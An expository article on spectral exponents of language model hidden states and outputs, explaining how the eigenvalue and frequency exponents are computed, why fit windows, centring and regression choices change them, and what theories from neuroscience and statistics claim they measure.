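# Spectral exponents of language model activations and outputs: what they measure and how reliable they are

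## What is a spectral exponent?

A spectral exponent is the slope of a power law fitted to a spectrum, which is a list of numbers showing how the variation in some data divides among its components. Neuroscientists fit such slopes to recordings of brain activity, and machine-learning researchers fit them to the internal activity and output of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Calculating the exponent takes little computing power and no labelled data, and researchers have proposed it as an indicator of training progress, reasoning, errors in an answer and how a model organises its internal activity.

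How useful a spectral exponent is depends on what it measures and whether it stays the same when recomputed on a different sample of text or set of prompts. Most of the evidence on both comes from open models with at most about 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

The term "spectral exponent" refers to two different quantities that are computed from the same data. The eigenvalue exponent, α, describes how a model's activity spreads over directions in a high-dimensional space. The frequency exponent, β, describes how some quantity rises and falls along a text.

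### From text to matrix

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from that vector and, in the usual design, the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state or activation vector. In GPT-2-medium, an early OpenAI model with 24 layers, each hidden state has 1,024 numbers. Stacking the hidden states of a 256-token text at one layer gives a matrix with 256 rows, one per token, and 1,024 columns, one per dimension.

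Researchers fill the rows in different ways. Liu (2026), in *The Spectral Geometry of Thought*, uses all the tokens of a single text. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) pools about 130,000 hidden states from a batch of inputs. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use 15,000 web texts and keep one row per text, the hidden state of its last token, because the model predicts the next token directly from that vector. The columns mean the same thing in all three papers, but Liu's matrix captures variation within one text and Li's captures variation between texts, so the two can give different exponents for the same layer of the same model without either being wrong.

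### How variance spreads over directions

A toy case with eight tokens and two dimensions is enough to show the calculation.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Dimension 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

(The table lies on its side to save space; in the matrix each token is a row.)

The covariance matrix measures how much each dimension varies and how much each pair of dimensions varies together. It is computed by subtracting each column's mean, multiplying the columns together pair by pair, and averaging over tokens. If X is the matrix after the subtraction and N is its number of rows, the covariance matrix is Σ = XᵀX / N. Some authors divide by N − 1 instead, which rescales every entry equally and doesn't change the exponent. Here both means are zero, the variances are 4 and 1, and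 the average product of the two dimensions is 0.

In a real model the dimensions are correlated, so we learn little from the variances of single columns. We use the eigenvalues of Σ instead. We can picture the hidden states as a cloud of points that is longest in one direction, next longest in a second direction perpendicular to the first, and so on through all the dimensions. The eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, λ_3, …, sorted from large to small, are the variances along these directions, and their sum is the total variance. In the toy case they are 4 and 1, so the first direction holds 80% of the variance.

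A power law is a particular rule for how the eigenvalues shrink with rank:

λ_j ∝ j^(-α)

With α = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first and the hundredth is a hundredth of it. With α = 2, those fractions become a hundredth and a ten-thousandth. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log λ_j = constant − α log j, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope −α when eigenvalue is plotted against rank with both axes logarithmic. The toy eigenvalues fit α = 2 exactly, since 2^(-2) = 1/4, but two points always lie on a line. A real spectrum has hundreds or thousands of points, which may not.

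Small differences in α matter more than they look. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, worked out what ideal power laws imply for a space of 768 dimensions:

| α | Variance held by the largest direction | Variance held by the top 10% of directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9% | 51.9% |
| 1.0 | 13.8% | 68.2% |
| 1.2 | 23.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.5 | 39.4% | 93.9% |
| 2.0 | 60.8% | 99.3% |

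A large α therefore means that a few directions hold most of the variance. Jha and Reagen report values of about 1.1 to 1.3 for LLaMA models, which fall in the middle of the table. The models they trained had at most 250 million parameters, and they measured the wider vectors inside each layer's feed-forward block, which are closely related to the hidden state but distinct from it.

Fitting α to a network's activations is a recent practice. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) fitted it for image-recognition networks in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, prompted by a finding that activity in the visual cortex of mice follows a power law with α close to 1. For language models, Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* reports roughly straight log-log plots for the activation covariance of GPT-2-small, computed from about 10,000 random text sequences.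 It also reports power laws in the weight matrices of GPT-2-medium and a very clear one in the co-occurrence statistics of the training text itself, though the weight and text spectra both fell sharply at the last ranks. Straight stretches on log-log plots are thus easy to find, and whoever fits a line has to decide where the stretch begins and ends, a range called the fit window.

### How a series varies along the text

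A different calculation on the same matrix treats the values in a single column, taken token by token, as a time series, rather than the rows as a cloud of points. The text alone can also provide a series, such as the length of each sentence or each word's rank in a frequency list.

Any such series is a sum of waves. A frequency of 1/8 cycle per token means one full rise and fall every eight tokens, and 1/2 is the fastest oscillation that a token-indexed series can show. The power S(f) is the strength of the wave at frequency f. *Fractal Illusions*, a study of sentence lengths in randomly generated texts, uses the standard recipe: *Fractal Illusions* (2025) takes the Fourier transform x̂(f) of the series, computes S(f) = |x̂(f)|² / N, and fits a line on log-log axes at the low frequencies. The frequency exponent is the downward slope of that line:

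S(f) ∝ f^(-β)

If β is 0, every frequency has equal power and the series is white noise, in which no value helps to predict another. If β is positive, slow swings are stronger than fast ones.

Many researchers measure the same property with the Hurst exponent, H, which they often estimate by detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA). *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (Montemurro and Degli Esposti, 2025) describes the steps. Researchers subtract the mean from the series and compute its running total. They then divide the running total into windows of equal length L, fit a trend (usually a straight line) within each window, and compute the typical deviation from the trend, F(L). They repeat this for other window lengths. If F(L) grows as L^H, its slope on log-log axes is H. When the values are independent of one another, H = 0.5,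 and making the windows four times as long doubles F(L). With H = 0.7, the same change multiplies F(L) by about 2.6, because deviations in one direction tend to persist.

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) applied this to hidden states. They had GPT-2-medium generate 256 tokens and recorded 32 dimensions from each of four layers at every step, which gave 128 series of 256 values. They estimated H for each series from windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens, then averaged the estimates.

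The frequency exponent depends on token order, but the eigenvalue exponent does not, as the toy matrix shows. In the original order, dimension 1 makes one slow swing over the eight tokens, and about 85% of its power is at the lowest frequency, 1/8. If the tokens are rearranged in the order 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8, keeping each token's two numbers together, dimension 1 becomes 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on, and all its power moves to the highest frequency, 1/2. Dimension 2, which changed sign at every token, now changes sign at every second one. The rearrangement changes the frequency spectrum of both dimensions but leaves the eigenvalues at 4 and 1.

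Reordering the tokens of any matrix leaves its covariance unchanged, because the covariance is an average over tokens. But randomly shuffling a long series flattens its frequency spectrum, so β falls to about 0 and H to about 0.5. For example, Montemurro and Degli Esposti cite DFA exponents of 0.6 to 0.8 for human texts, and of about 0.5 for the same texts with their words shuffled.

Shuffling the rows of a matrix of computed hidden states does not change the eigenvalue exponent α. However, α could change if the text is shuffled before the model processes it, because each hidden state depends on the tokens before it.

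### Weight spectra and conversions

The theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation concerns exponents of a model's weight matrices, which are different from exponents of its hidden states. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), for example, fits them to the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a matrix of the model's learned parameters, so the calculation doesn't involve a prompt. The value of these weight exponents is disputed. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026), Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist reset or re-randomised certain layers without hurting a network's accuracy, and the exponents scattered far outside the supposedly healthy range. That dispute doesn't settle anything about exponents of hidden states.

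Even among exponents of the same object, authors use different conventions, often with the same Greek letter. Three conversions prevent most false comparisons.

Some authors fit the singular values of the matrix X instead of the eigenvalues of its covariance. Each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value, divided by N, so if singular values fall as k^(-a), eigenvalues fall as k^(-2a), and the exponent doubles. Liu fits singular values, and one of the figures he reports for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, is 0.832. Doubling it gives 1.66, a steeper spectrum than the 1.1 to 1.3 of Jha and Reagen. The comparison is still loose because Liu's formula does not subtract the column means first, and a large mean can inflate the leading singular value. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) writes the law for transformer activations as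 λ_j ∝ j^(-2ρ) and gives 2ρ as about 1.2 to 1.3. That range needs no doubling because α is the whole of 2ρ.

The exponents above describe how eigenvalue size falls with rank. Other authors fit a density, which describes how many eigenvalues lie near each size. If the eigenvalue at rank n is A n^(-s), then the number of eigenvalues larger than λ is (A/λ)^(1/s). Differentiating with respect to λ gives a density that falls as λ^-(1+1/s). *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) derives this result for recordings of neurons, in the limit of many eigenvalues. A rank exponent of 1 corresponds to a density exponent of 2, and a rank exponent of 2 to a density exponent of 1.5. Because the density exponent falls as the rank exponent rises, a reader who confuses them will get the sign of an effect wrong as well as its size. Weight-matrix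 exponents are usually density exponents. The range of 2 to 6 that Mason-Williams and colleagues tested corresponds to rank exponents from 1 down to 0.2, and the value of about 2.85 that Zhang and colleagues give for Llama-3.1 corresponds to about 0.54.

For stationary noise, whose statistical properties stay the same along the series, the frequency exponent is β = 2H − 1. An H of 0.5 gives β = 0, and an H of 0.7 gives β = 0.4. The formula fails for series that drift with no tendency to return. For example, a random walk has a β of about 2, which would imply an H of 1.5, but H for stationary noise lies between 0 and 1. Montemurro and Degli Esposti write α for the DFA exponent, which is H and is unrelated to eigenvalues.

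α and β do not determine each other. For example, shuffling the rows of a matrix can change β without changing α. Evidence about one is therefore not evidence about the other.

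## How is the exponent of an activation spectrum computed?

To compute the exponent, researchers choose a layer, collect hidden states, subtract the mean, form the covariance matrix, sort its eigenvalues, choose a fit window, and regress the logarithm of each eigenvalue on the logarithm of its rank. Most of these steps involve choices that differ between published papers. The choice of fit window matters most. For the artificial spectrum analyzed below, the windows researchers use give exponents from 1 to 2.

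### Choosing the layer and the rows

The exponent α differs from layer to layer. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that in transformers α rises with depth and falls over training, so a value is hard to interpret without its layer and checkpoint. The pattern can differ in image networks, where Ghosh and colleagues (2022) found α mostly below 1 in the middle layers of convolutional networks, mostly above 1 in those of vision transformers, and close to 1 at the deepest layer of both. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) uses the deepest stored layer. In its 36-layer language models, exponents from early and middle layers were only weakly or inconsistently related to training efficiency.

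The choice of rows matters too. Liu and colleagues pool every token from a fixed set of held-out texts and reuse that set for every model and checkpoint. For texts of equal length, a standard identity shows how pooling relates to using a single text or one vector per text:

pooled covariance = average covariance within texts + covariance of the text means

A spectrum computed from a single prompt leaves out the second term, the variation between texts. Using the last-token vector from each text includes that variation, but also any effects specific to final tokens. Pooling tokens from many texts combines both terms, in proportions that depend on how varied the texts are.

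The number of rows also limits which fit windows are possible. After centring, N rows give at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. A 256-token prompt in a model with 1,024 dimensions therefore gives at most 255, which rules out a fit over ranks 400 to 800. Having too few rows also distorts the nonzero eigenvalues (see the section on sample size).

### Centring and outlier dimensions

Some researchers don't subtract the mean. The published algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues averages the outer product of each raw vector with itself, which gives the covariance matrix plus μμᵀ, where μ is the mean hidden state. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, point out that this added term has rank one, meaning it acts along a single direction, and doesn't change the exponent of a power law.

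Skipping the centring adds a rank-one term to the covariance matrix. This term has little effect on the spectrum as a whole, but it can change the first few eigenvalues a lot. It can raise the j-th eigenvalue no higher than the old (j − 1)-th, so if λ_j = 1/j, the tenth eigenvalue can rise from 1/10 to at most 1/9. The first eigenvalue has no such limit. Skipping the centring therefore has little effect on a fit that starts at rank 10, but it may substantially distort one that starts at rank 1.

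Outlier dimensions, the few coordinates of a transformer's hidden state that can be far larger than the rest, cause a similar problem. Centring removes it only if the coordinate is about equally large on every token, because its variance is then close to zero. A coordinate that equals 100 on one token in a hundred and 0 otherwise has a variance of 99, so it will dominate the top of the spectrum if the other coordinates have variances near 1. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance would prevent this, but it replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix, which generally has a different exponent.

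If the first eigenvalue of the spectrum λ_j = 1/j is made ten times larger, a regression over the first ten ranks gives α = 1.72 instead of 1, but a regression that starts at rank 10 still gives exactly 1.

### Choosing the fit window

One reason to start a fit at around rank 10 is to avoid outliers, but researchers have also chosen fitting windows for other reasons, and some have given no reason.

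*Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Jiang, Zhou and Huang, 2020) fitted the exponent to only the first ten components in small networks that classify handwritten digits, with 200 units per layer. The spectrum dropped abruptly near rank 10, and the first ten components held more than 95% of the variance.

*Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome* (Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of eight people looking at photographs and fitted the spectrum of visual cortex from rank 10 to about 100, leaving out most of the ranks that Jiang's group kept. *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis* (Davidovich and Roudi, 2022) reanalysed recordings from mouse visual cortex and reports that the original experimenters fitted ranks 11 to 500 out of almost 3,000. Paquette and colleagues used ranks 11 to 200 for image networks.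 *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) fitted 260 vision models from rank 10 to 0.9d, where d is the number of dimensions, and calls this range a heuristic.

For language models, Liu and colleagues change the window with model size, using ranks 100 to 200 for 12-layer models, 200 to 400 for 36 layers and 400 to 800 for 48 layers. They argue that a larger model learns more directions, so the boundary between what it has learned and the unresolved tail lies at a higher rank. They calibrated the window on the smallest models and moved it to higher ranks for larger ones. This is a reasonable guess, but if it is wrong, exponents from models of different sizes describe different parts of the spectrum. Comparisons between models of the same size don't have this problem.

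An artificial spectrum with a bend shows how much the window matters. Let there be 1,000 dimensions, with

λ_j = 1/j up to rank 100, and λ_j = 100/j² beyond it.

Both formulas give 0.01 at rank 100. From rank 10 to rank 100, the eigenvalue falls from 0.1 to 0.01, a factor of 10, while the rank grows by the same factor, so α is exactly log 10 / log 10 = 1. From rank 200 to rank 400, the same matrix's eigenvalue falls from 0.0025 to 0.000625, a factor of 4, while the rank doubles, so α is exactly log 4 / log 2 = 2.

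The last column below shows the result of applying each published window to this spectrum. The two cortex rows use the original weights, which are larger for early ranks, and the other rows weight all ranks equally.

| Window from | Data | Ranks | α for the bent spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Digit-recognition networks | 1–10 | 1.00 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Human visual cortex | 10–100 | 1.00 |
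| Paquette and colleagues | Image networks | 11–200 | 1.26 |
| Davidovich and Roudi | Mouse visual cortex | 11–500 | 1.38 |
| Arputharaj and colleagues | Vision models | 10–900 | 1.76 |
| Liu and colleagues | Language models | 100–200, 200–400 or 400–800 | 2.00 |

Arputharaj and colleagues observed a bend in spectra from vision models with about 1,000 dimensions, which looked nearly flat over most ranks and then fell steeply. Changing the fitting window also reversed one of their results. On a flower-recognition dataset, the rank correlation between α and accuracy was about +0.3 with their usual window and −0.29 with a window that stopped at half the dimensions, and both values were statistically significant. Stopping at 0.8d rather than 0.9d made almost no difference. They saw no clear theoretical reason to prefer any of the ranges they tried.

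A bend too slight to see can still change the fitted exponent. Paquette and colleagues proved that if data with a power-law spectrum of exponent α pass through a layer of random weights and a polynomial activation function of degree p, the resulting eigenvalues are, up to constant factors, (log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α over nearly all ranks j. The logarithm has little effect on the slope at very high ranks, where the exponent is that of the input, but it lowers the slope considerably at ordinary ranks. With an input exponent of 1.31 and activation functions of degree 2 or 3, lines fitted over ranks 11 to 200 had slopes between 1.06 and 1.17. A difference of 0.2 between the exponents of two layers could therefore come entirely from a logarithmic correction.

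### Regression and goodness of fit

Ordinary least squares gives every rank the same weight, and high ranks crowd together on a logarithmic axis. In the window from 10 to 900, 800 of the 891 points lie beyond rank 100, which is why the fit to the bent spectrum gives 1.76, much closer to 2 than to 1. Weighting each point by 1/rank, as the mouse experimenters did, lowers the estimate to 1.47. Ghosh and colleagues used a milder weight, 1/log(rank), for human cortex. The weights would make no difference for an exact power law. Another common adjustment, dividing all the eigenvalues by their sum, moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope.

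A high R², which researchers often quote to support a fit, does not show that a spectrum follows a power law. R² is the share of the variation in log eigenvalue that the fitted line accounts for. The fit to the bent spectrum over ranks 10 to 900 has an R² of 0.98, even though no stretch of that spectrum has the fitted slope of 1.76. An exponential spectrum is not a power law over any range, but if λ_j = e^(−j/50), a straight-line fit over ranks 10 to 100 gives α = 0.84 with an R² of 0.92.

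R² is high because sorted eigenvalues can only fall with rank, and almost any smoothly falling curve correlates strongly with log rank. R² also measures how much better the fitted line is than a horizontal line, but the useful comparison is with other falling curves. Ghosh and colleagues counted an area of human cortex as following a power law if R² was above 0.6, a threshold the exponential would easily exceed. Paquette and colleagues found values of at least 0.97 in every layer they examined, whether or not they had trained the network.

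Outside spectra, too, a regression line can have a high R² even when the data curve on log-log axes. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes data on a large population of interconnected blogs whose distribution curved visibly, but the regression line still had an R² of 0.898. A log-normal distribution fitted far better, with a log-likelihood about 1,263 units higher than that of the best power law.

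A quick check is to split the window and fit each part separately. For the bent spectrum, the exponent is 1 over ranks 10 to 100 and 2 over ranks 100 to 900, so the R² of 0.98 is not good evidence of a single power law.

### What likelihood tests and Bayesian interpolation add

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) presents the best-known alternative to log-log regression. The method applies to values drawn from a probability distribution, such as the populations of cities. It first estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, along with x_min, the smallest value from which the power law holds. It then measures the distance between the data and the fitted law, and rejects the law if a test on that distance gives a p-value of 0.1 or less. Finally, it uses a likelihood ratio to compare the power law with other distributions, such as the log-normal.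 The method ruled out a power law for some of the 24 datasets tested, all of which researchers had described as following one.

Writing τ for the density exponent, the maximum-likelihood estimate for continuous data is

τ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

where the sum runs over the n values at or above x_min. Since τ = 1 + 1/α, the corresponding rank exponent is simply the average of ln(x_i / x_min). Anyone can compute this average for the first n eigenvalues, with λ_n as x_min. For an exact power law with α = 1 and n = 100 it gives 0.97.

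The point estimate therefore works tolerably well for eigenvalues, but the error bars and p-values don't, because they assume that each value is an independent draw. The eigenvalues of one covariance matrix are not independent, since they all depend on the same data. A layer with 1,000 dimensions also has 1,000 eigenvalues however much text goes through it, and extra text only brings each one closer to a fixed population value. The standard error of Clauset and colleagues, (τ − 1)/√n, shrinks as the number of draws n grows, but a spectrum has no equivalent of collecting more draws.

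Error bars on ranked data can be misleading. In their own simulations, they drew 10,000 values from a power law with τ = 2.5. Least squares on a plot of value against rank gave a close estimate, 2.487, but the reported standard error was 0.0003, about one-fortieth of the actual error.

The likelihood method and spectral fits also often keep different eigenvalues. The likelihood method discards everything below x_min and keeps the largest eigenvalues, which are the first ranks of the spectrum. Spectral fits often discard those ranks as outliers and keep the small eigenvalues. The "tail" of a distribution of eigenvalues is the largest ones, while the "tail" of a ranked spectrum is the smallest.

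Davidovich and Roudi start from this difference between a distribution and a scaling law, which relates one quantity to another, here eigenvalue to rank. Their Bayesian interpolation treats the ranked eigenvalues as a noisy curve and computes a probability distribution over its slope and height. The method requires an assumption about the noise, and Davidovich and Roudi tried three: constant noise on the eigenvalue, constant noise on its logarithm, and noise on the logarithm with a variance that grows with rank. The last is equivalent to weighting by 1/rank.

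They applied all three to seven recordings of mouse visual cortex responding to natural images, to test whether α exceeds 1. Each fit looked precise, but the same recording could fall above or below 1 depending on the noise model. Including the ranks beyond 500 raised α under all three models, and in some recordings α kept rising as they raised the starting rank above 11. The choice of recipe was therefore the main source of uncertainty, and no single fit's error bar included it. Comparing recipes can also show when a conclusion does not depend on the choice. For responses to simpler, eight-dimensional stimuli, where the theoretical bound was 1.25, every recipe put α above the bound by roughly 15%.

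The method still assumes a power law, and it treats the noise at each rank as independent, which Davidovich and Roudi doubt is true of real recordings. A language model, by contrast, produces the same hidden states each time it is given the same text, up to rounding, so scatter around the line reflects the choice of text and the spectrum's deviations from an exact power law.

### Effective rank and participation ratio

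Two other summaries of the spectrum, the participation ratio and effective rank, don't need a fit window. The participation ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ². Effective rank is exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j), where p_j is the share of variance in direction j. Both equal k when k directions hold equal variance and the rest hold none.

For an exact power law, α and the number of dimensions fix both measures. With α = 1 over 1,000 dimensions, the eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3, … sum to 7.485 and their squares sum to 1.644. The participation ratio is 7.485² / 1.644, or about 34. Similar sums give the rest of this table:

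| α | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 510 | 787 |
| 1 | 34 | 180 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.1 |

The relation holds only over the dimensions that the power law covers. Jiang and colleagues found that it roughly agreed with their digit networks, but only when they set the number of dimensions to 30 or 35, although each layer had 200 units. For α = 1, using 35 dimensions instead of 200 lowers the predicted participation ratio from 21 to about 11.

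Effective rank also depends on whether it is computed from eigenvalues or singular values. Ghosh and colleagues and Jha and Reagen use eigenvalues, while Arputharaj and colleagues use singular values, following an earlier metric called RankMe. Singular values fall half as fast on log-log axes, so the spectrum with α = 1 has an effective rank of 180 when computed from eigenvalues and 787 when computed from singular values.

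The participation ratio and effective rank also include the largest eigenvalues, which a fit window can leave out. If the first eigenvalue of the α = 1 spectrum grows tenfold, the participation ratio drops from 34 to 2.7 and the effective rank from 180 to 17, while a fit from rank 10 onward still gives an exponent of exactly 1. Jha and Reagen note that one very large eigenvalue can cap the participation ratio, because squaring the eigenvalues magnifies the largest.

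Conversely, two spectra can have the same participation ratio but different exponents. For example, the spectrum λ_j = j^(−0.5) over 1,000 dimensions has a participation ratio of 510. Raising its first eigenvalue from 1 to 12.25 puts 17% of the variance in that direction and lowers the participation ratio to 34, the same as for the pure power law with α = 1. A fit from rank 10 gives an exponent of 0.5 for the modified spectrum and 1 for the pure power law. Their effective ranks also differ, at 413 and 180 respectively, because effective rank is more sensitive than the participation ratio to the many small eigenvalues.

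The two rank measures diverge in this way in trained language models. When Jha and Reagen widened the feed-forward blocks of their small LLaMA models, their fitted trends showed that doubling the width multiplied effective rank by about 1.8 to 2.1 but the participation ratio by only 1.3 to 1.5, though the participation-ratio trends were noisy. They concluded that most of the added directions carried little variance.

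The rank measures are also defined where no power law fits. Ghosh and colleagues found that the power-law fit had an R² below 0.6 in several higher areas of human visual cortex, so they had no meaningful α to report there. They could still compare those areas with the rest by effective rank, which rose along the visual hierarchy.

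## What is the activation exponent supposed to measure?

The fitted slope α describes how variance is spread over directions, but judging whether 0.9 is better or worse than 1.3 requires a theory. Researchers have borrowed one theory from neuroscience, which relates α to how smoothly a neural code responds to small changes in its input, and another from statistics, which relates it to whether a model can fit noisy data without making worse predictions on new data. A third theory, from the study of kernel models, links α to how much a network still has to learn. Language models only partly satisfy the assumptions of each theory.

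### Smooth codes

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in awake mice while showing them large sets of images, including 2,800 photographs. The n-th eigenvalue of the neurons' covariance fell roughly as 1/n, so α was close to 1. This result persisted after the experimenters removed the images' own power-law spectrum. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* disputes how the mouse exponent was estimated.

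Stringer's group explained the value as a compromise. A population carries the most information when its responses are uncorrelated and spread over many directions, but it is most robust when they are correlated and confined to a few. The group proved that the spread is limited: if the inputs vary along d dimensions (here d refers to the input, not the layer) and the code is differentiable, the eigenvalues must fall faster than n^-(1+2/d). The lower bound on α is therefore 1.5 for d = 4 and 1.25 for d = 8. For natural images d is presumably large, which puts the bound just above 1.

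A simple case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional space that wraps around at its edges, and each principal component of the code is a wave across that space. The number of waves with frequency up to k grows as k^d, so the wave at rank j has a frequency of about j^(1/d). A wave's squared slope is proportional to its variance times its squared frequency. With λ_j = j^(-α), the squared slope of the whole code is therefore proportional to

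Σ j^(2/d) · j^(-α)

This sum over infinitely many ranks is finite only if α − 2/d is greater than 1. Otherwise, the code is infinitely sensitive to small changes in the input, and neuroscientists call it fractal.

The theorem assumes infinitely many neurons. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the sum has 1,000 terms and is always finite, so sensitivity changes gradually as α crosses the bound. For d = 8, where the bound is 1.25, sensitivity (the squared slope per unit of variance, in units of the slowest wave) falls from about 2.5 at α = 1 to 1.5 at α = 1.5. The theorem also concerns how the spectrum behaves as rank goes to infinity, so an exponent fitted to the first ten ranks, or to any finite window, can't show whether the condition holds.

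A steep spectrum doesn't guarantee a smooth code either. A code that outputs 1 for half of all possible inputs and 0 for the other half has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Its spectrum is as steep as possible, but its output jumps at the border between the halves.

It is also unclear whether a fractal code is bad. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* (Tatsukawa and Teramae, 2025) analyses Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observer could recover the stimulus from noisy responses. It proves that a high-dimensional population code does not degrade in the highly sensitive regime, and instead explains the cortical exponent by a trade-off between coding efficiency and energy use. If this is right, the theorem behind the smoothness bound is still valid, but it no longer explains why a brain or a network would need to respect the bound.

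For text, it is also unclear what d would be. Text is a sequence of discrete tokens, and a function of discrete inputs has no derivative. We could treat the vectors that represent the tokens as continuous inputs, but d would then depend on how we count dimensions. If each token's vector varied along 10 dimensions, a 256-token text would have d = 2,560 and a bound of 1.0008. If texts as a whole varied along only 10 dimensions, the bound would be 1.2. The exponents of 1.1 to 1.3 that Jha and Reagen found for small LLaMA models are all above the first bound but fall on both sides of the second. Whatever its exponent, the transformer's map from input vectors to hidden states is continuous, because it is built from finitely many continuous operations.

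### What happens when a network is forced to have a 1/n spectrum

In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) tested the smoothness idea directly by changing the spectrum and checking whether robustness changed. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with a penalty that pushed the eigenvalues from the tenth onward towards 1/n. They didn't know d for these images and assumed it was large enough to put the bound near 1. They then tested the networks on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes.

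In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty clearly improved robustness, even though training included no altered images. Deeper networks gave a more mixed picture:

| Network | Where the penalty applied | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | Last hidden layer only | None |
| Three fully connected layers | All hidden layers | Improved |
| Convolutional | Last hidden layer only | Improved |
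| Convolutional | All hidden layers | Improved by about as much |

Nassar and colleagues also whitened the middle layer of the fully connected network, which flattens that layer's spectrum. This made the network more fragile, and restoring a 1/n tail in the last hidden layer didn't undo the damage. The smoothness theorem applies to the overall function from input to final code, not to the layers between, so a network can have a good exponent at the last layer and still have a fragile step earlier on.

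For comparison, Nassar and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on how strongly the loss responds to changes in the input. These networks withstood adversarial attacks better than the ones with the spectral penalty, and their spectra did not follow 1/n. They conclude that a 1/n spectrum is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Their own result for the last layer alone suggests that it is not sufficient either.

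The direction of the effect also fits poorly with the smoothness idea. The ordinary one-layer network held most of its variance in far fewer directions than the penalised one. The penalty seems to have helped by spreading variance out, but the theorem identifies a problem only when variance is spread too widely. Jiang and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in their digit networks, where α over the first ten ranks rose from below 1 in the first layer to higher values in deeper layers, and the deeper layers withstood random noise better. But because they compared layers, the difference may have been due to depth rather than α. Nassar's experiment is better evidence about cause because it changed the spectrum deliberately.

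Repeating it on a language model would require a new definition of a small change, since even the smallest edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Robustness to small shifts in the input vectors is measurable, but it isn't the same as robustness to rewording.

### Overfitting without harm

A second argument for α near 1 comes from linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, including the random noise in their labels. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) examines when the exact fit with the smallest weights still has an error on new data that approaches the best possible as the number of examples, n, grows. Overfitting of this kind is called benign.

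Noise in the labels does little harm if the fit can hide it in many low-variance directions that barely affect predictions. Two quantities describe the directions beyond rank k:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i²

R_k is the participation ratio of the spectrum after removing its top k eigenvalues. Let k* be the smallest k at which r_k reaches a constant multiple of n. Label noise then adds k*/n + n/R_{k*} to the error, up to constant factors. Overfitting is benign only if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r_0/n all go to zero as n grows. The condition on r_0/n requires the total variance to be finite.

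Bartlett and colleagues applied this to infinitely many dimensions with eigenvalues

λ_k = k^(-α) / ln^s(k + 1)

and proved that overfitting is benign if and only if α = 1 and s > 1. (They write β for s, which has nothing to do with the frequency exponent.) The logarithm looks like a technical detail, but the result fails without it. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so a pure 1/k spectrum has infinite total variance and is not benign.

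Steeper power laws, with α above 1, fail for another reason, which is that k*/n does not shrink as n grows. The eigenvalues beyond rank k sum to about k^(1−α)/(α − 1), and dividing by λ_{k+1} gives r_k ≈ k/(α − 1), so k has to be proportional to n for r_k to reach a multiple of n. With α = 1 and s > 1, r_k is about k ln k/(s − 1), which grows slightly faster than k. Then k*/n does shrink, but only as 1/ln n, so going from 1,000 examples to 1,000,000 halves it.

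Ghosh and colleagues give the full condition in their 2022 paper on vision models, but shorten it to α = 1 when they use it with the smoothness theorem to explain why α near 1 should be good. The short version is misleading as a guide to reading a fitted spectrum. For example, the eigenvalue of the benign spectrum with s = 2 falls by a factor of 37 between ranks 10 and 100, so a line through those two points has a slope of 1.57. Between ranks 100 and 1,000 the slope is 1.35. Someone checking whether α is close to 1 would therefore reject this spectrum, even though it satisfies the theorem, and accept the pure 1/k spectrum, which doesn't satisfy it.

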